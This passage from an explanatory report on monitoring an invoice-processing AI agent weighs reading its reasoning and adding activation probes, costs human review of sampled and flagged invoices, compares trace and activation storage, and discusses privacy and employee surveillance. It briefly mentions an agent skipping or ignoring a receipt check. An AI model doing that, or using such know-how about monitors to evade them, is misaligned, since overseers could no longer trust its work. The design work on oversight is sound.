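If the company hosted the model itself, it could read the full reasoning, decide when to change the model, and add a probe, which it would have to retest after any fine-tuning. Those gains alone would hardly justify running a model for this agent, since the database already contains the evidence of a skipped or ignored receipt. They would be more useful for an agent whose mistakes no simple rule can detect.

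### Review time, storage and privacy

Most of the cost is people's time. The table assumes that the agent handles 20,000 invoices a month and that each review takes ten minutes and costs $5. The random sample of 460 invoices is large enough to check accuracy separately for those where the agent's stated confidence is high and those where it is moderate.

| Work per month | Reviews | Hours | Cost |
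|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 460 | 77 | $2,300 |
| False alarms on 1% of invoices | 200 | 33 | $1,000 |
| False alarms on 5% of invoices | 1,000 | 167 | $5,000 |

With false alarms on 1% of invoices, monitoring takes about 110 hours a month and costs about 17 cents per invoice. At 5%, it takes about 243 hours a month, and false alarms alone occupy roughly one full-time employee. Checking every invoice by hand would cost $100,000. These figures exclude real faults, the invoices that the agent passes to a person anyway, and the fees for the second language model.

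Investigating an incident can cost far more. METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries at OpenAI. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six, and the AI-assisted analysis used roughly $400,000 in API credits.

Text takes up much less storage than activations. A trace of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes, so six months of traces would come to about 5 gigabytes, or about 26 gigabytes if the log saved the whole conversation again at each of ten steps. For a model the size of Gemma-2-9B, storing every activation at two bytes per number would take up about 3 gigabytes per invoice, or 360 terabytes over six months. A company that hosts its own model should therefore save the probe's scores and discard most of the activations.

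Privacy is a better reason to limit what the company stores. Invoice traces can contain names, email addresses and bank details. Rao and colleagues note that timestamps and details of an agent's activity can still identify people, so removing the names may not be enough. Sending traces to another provider's model for grading also gives that provider the data.

The payment check needs only the order number, quantities, prices and lookup results. The company could keep these fields for every invoice and delete the full messages and reasoning summaries after, say, 30 days, except for flagged or sampled invoices. But if a supplier disputes a payment three months later, the company may know which check failed and no longer have the text that could explain why. The company keeps invoices in the fixed test set much longer, so it should replace the names and bank details in them with invented ones.

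Traces also record how employees work, including who overrode the agent and how quickly. If managers used these records to rate individuals, reviewers might hesitate to override the agent. The company should tell staff what it records and who can read it, and give managers only team totals.
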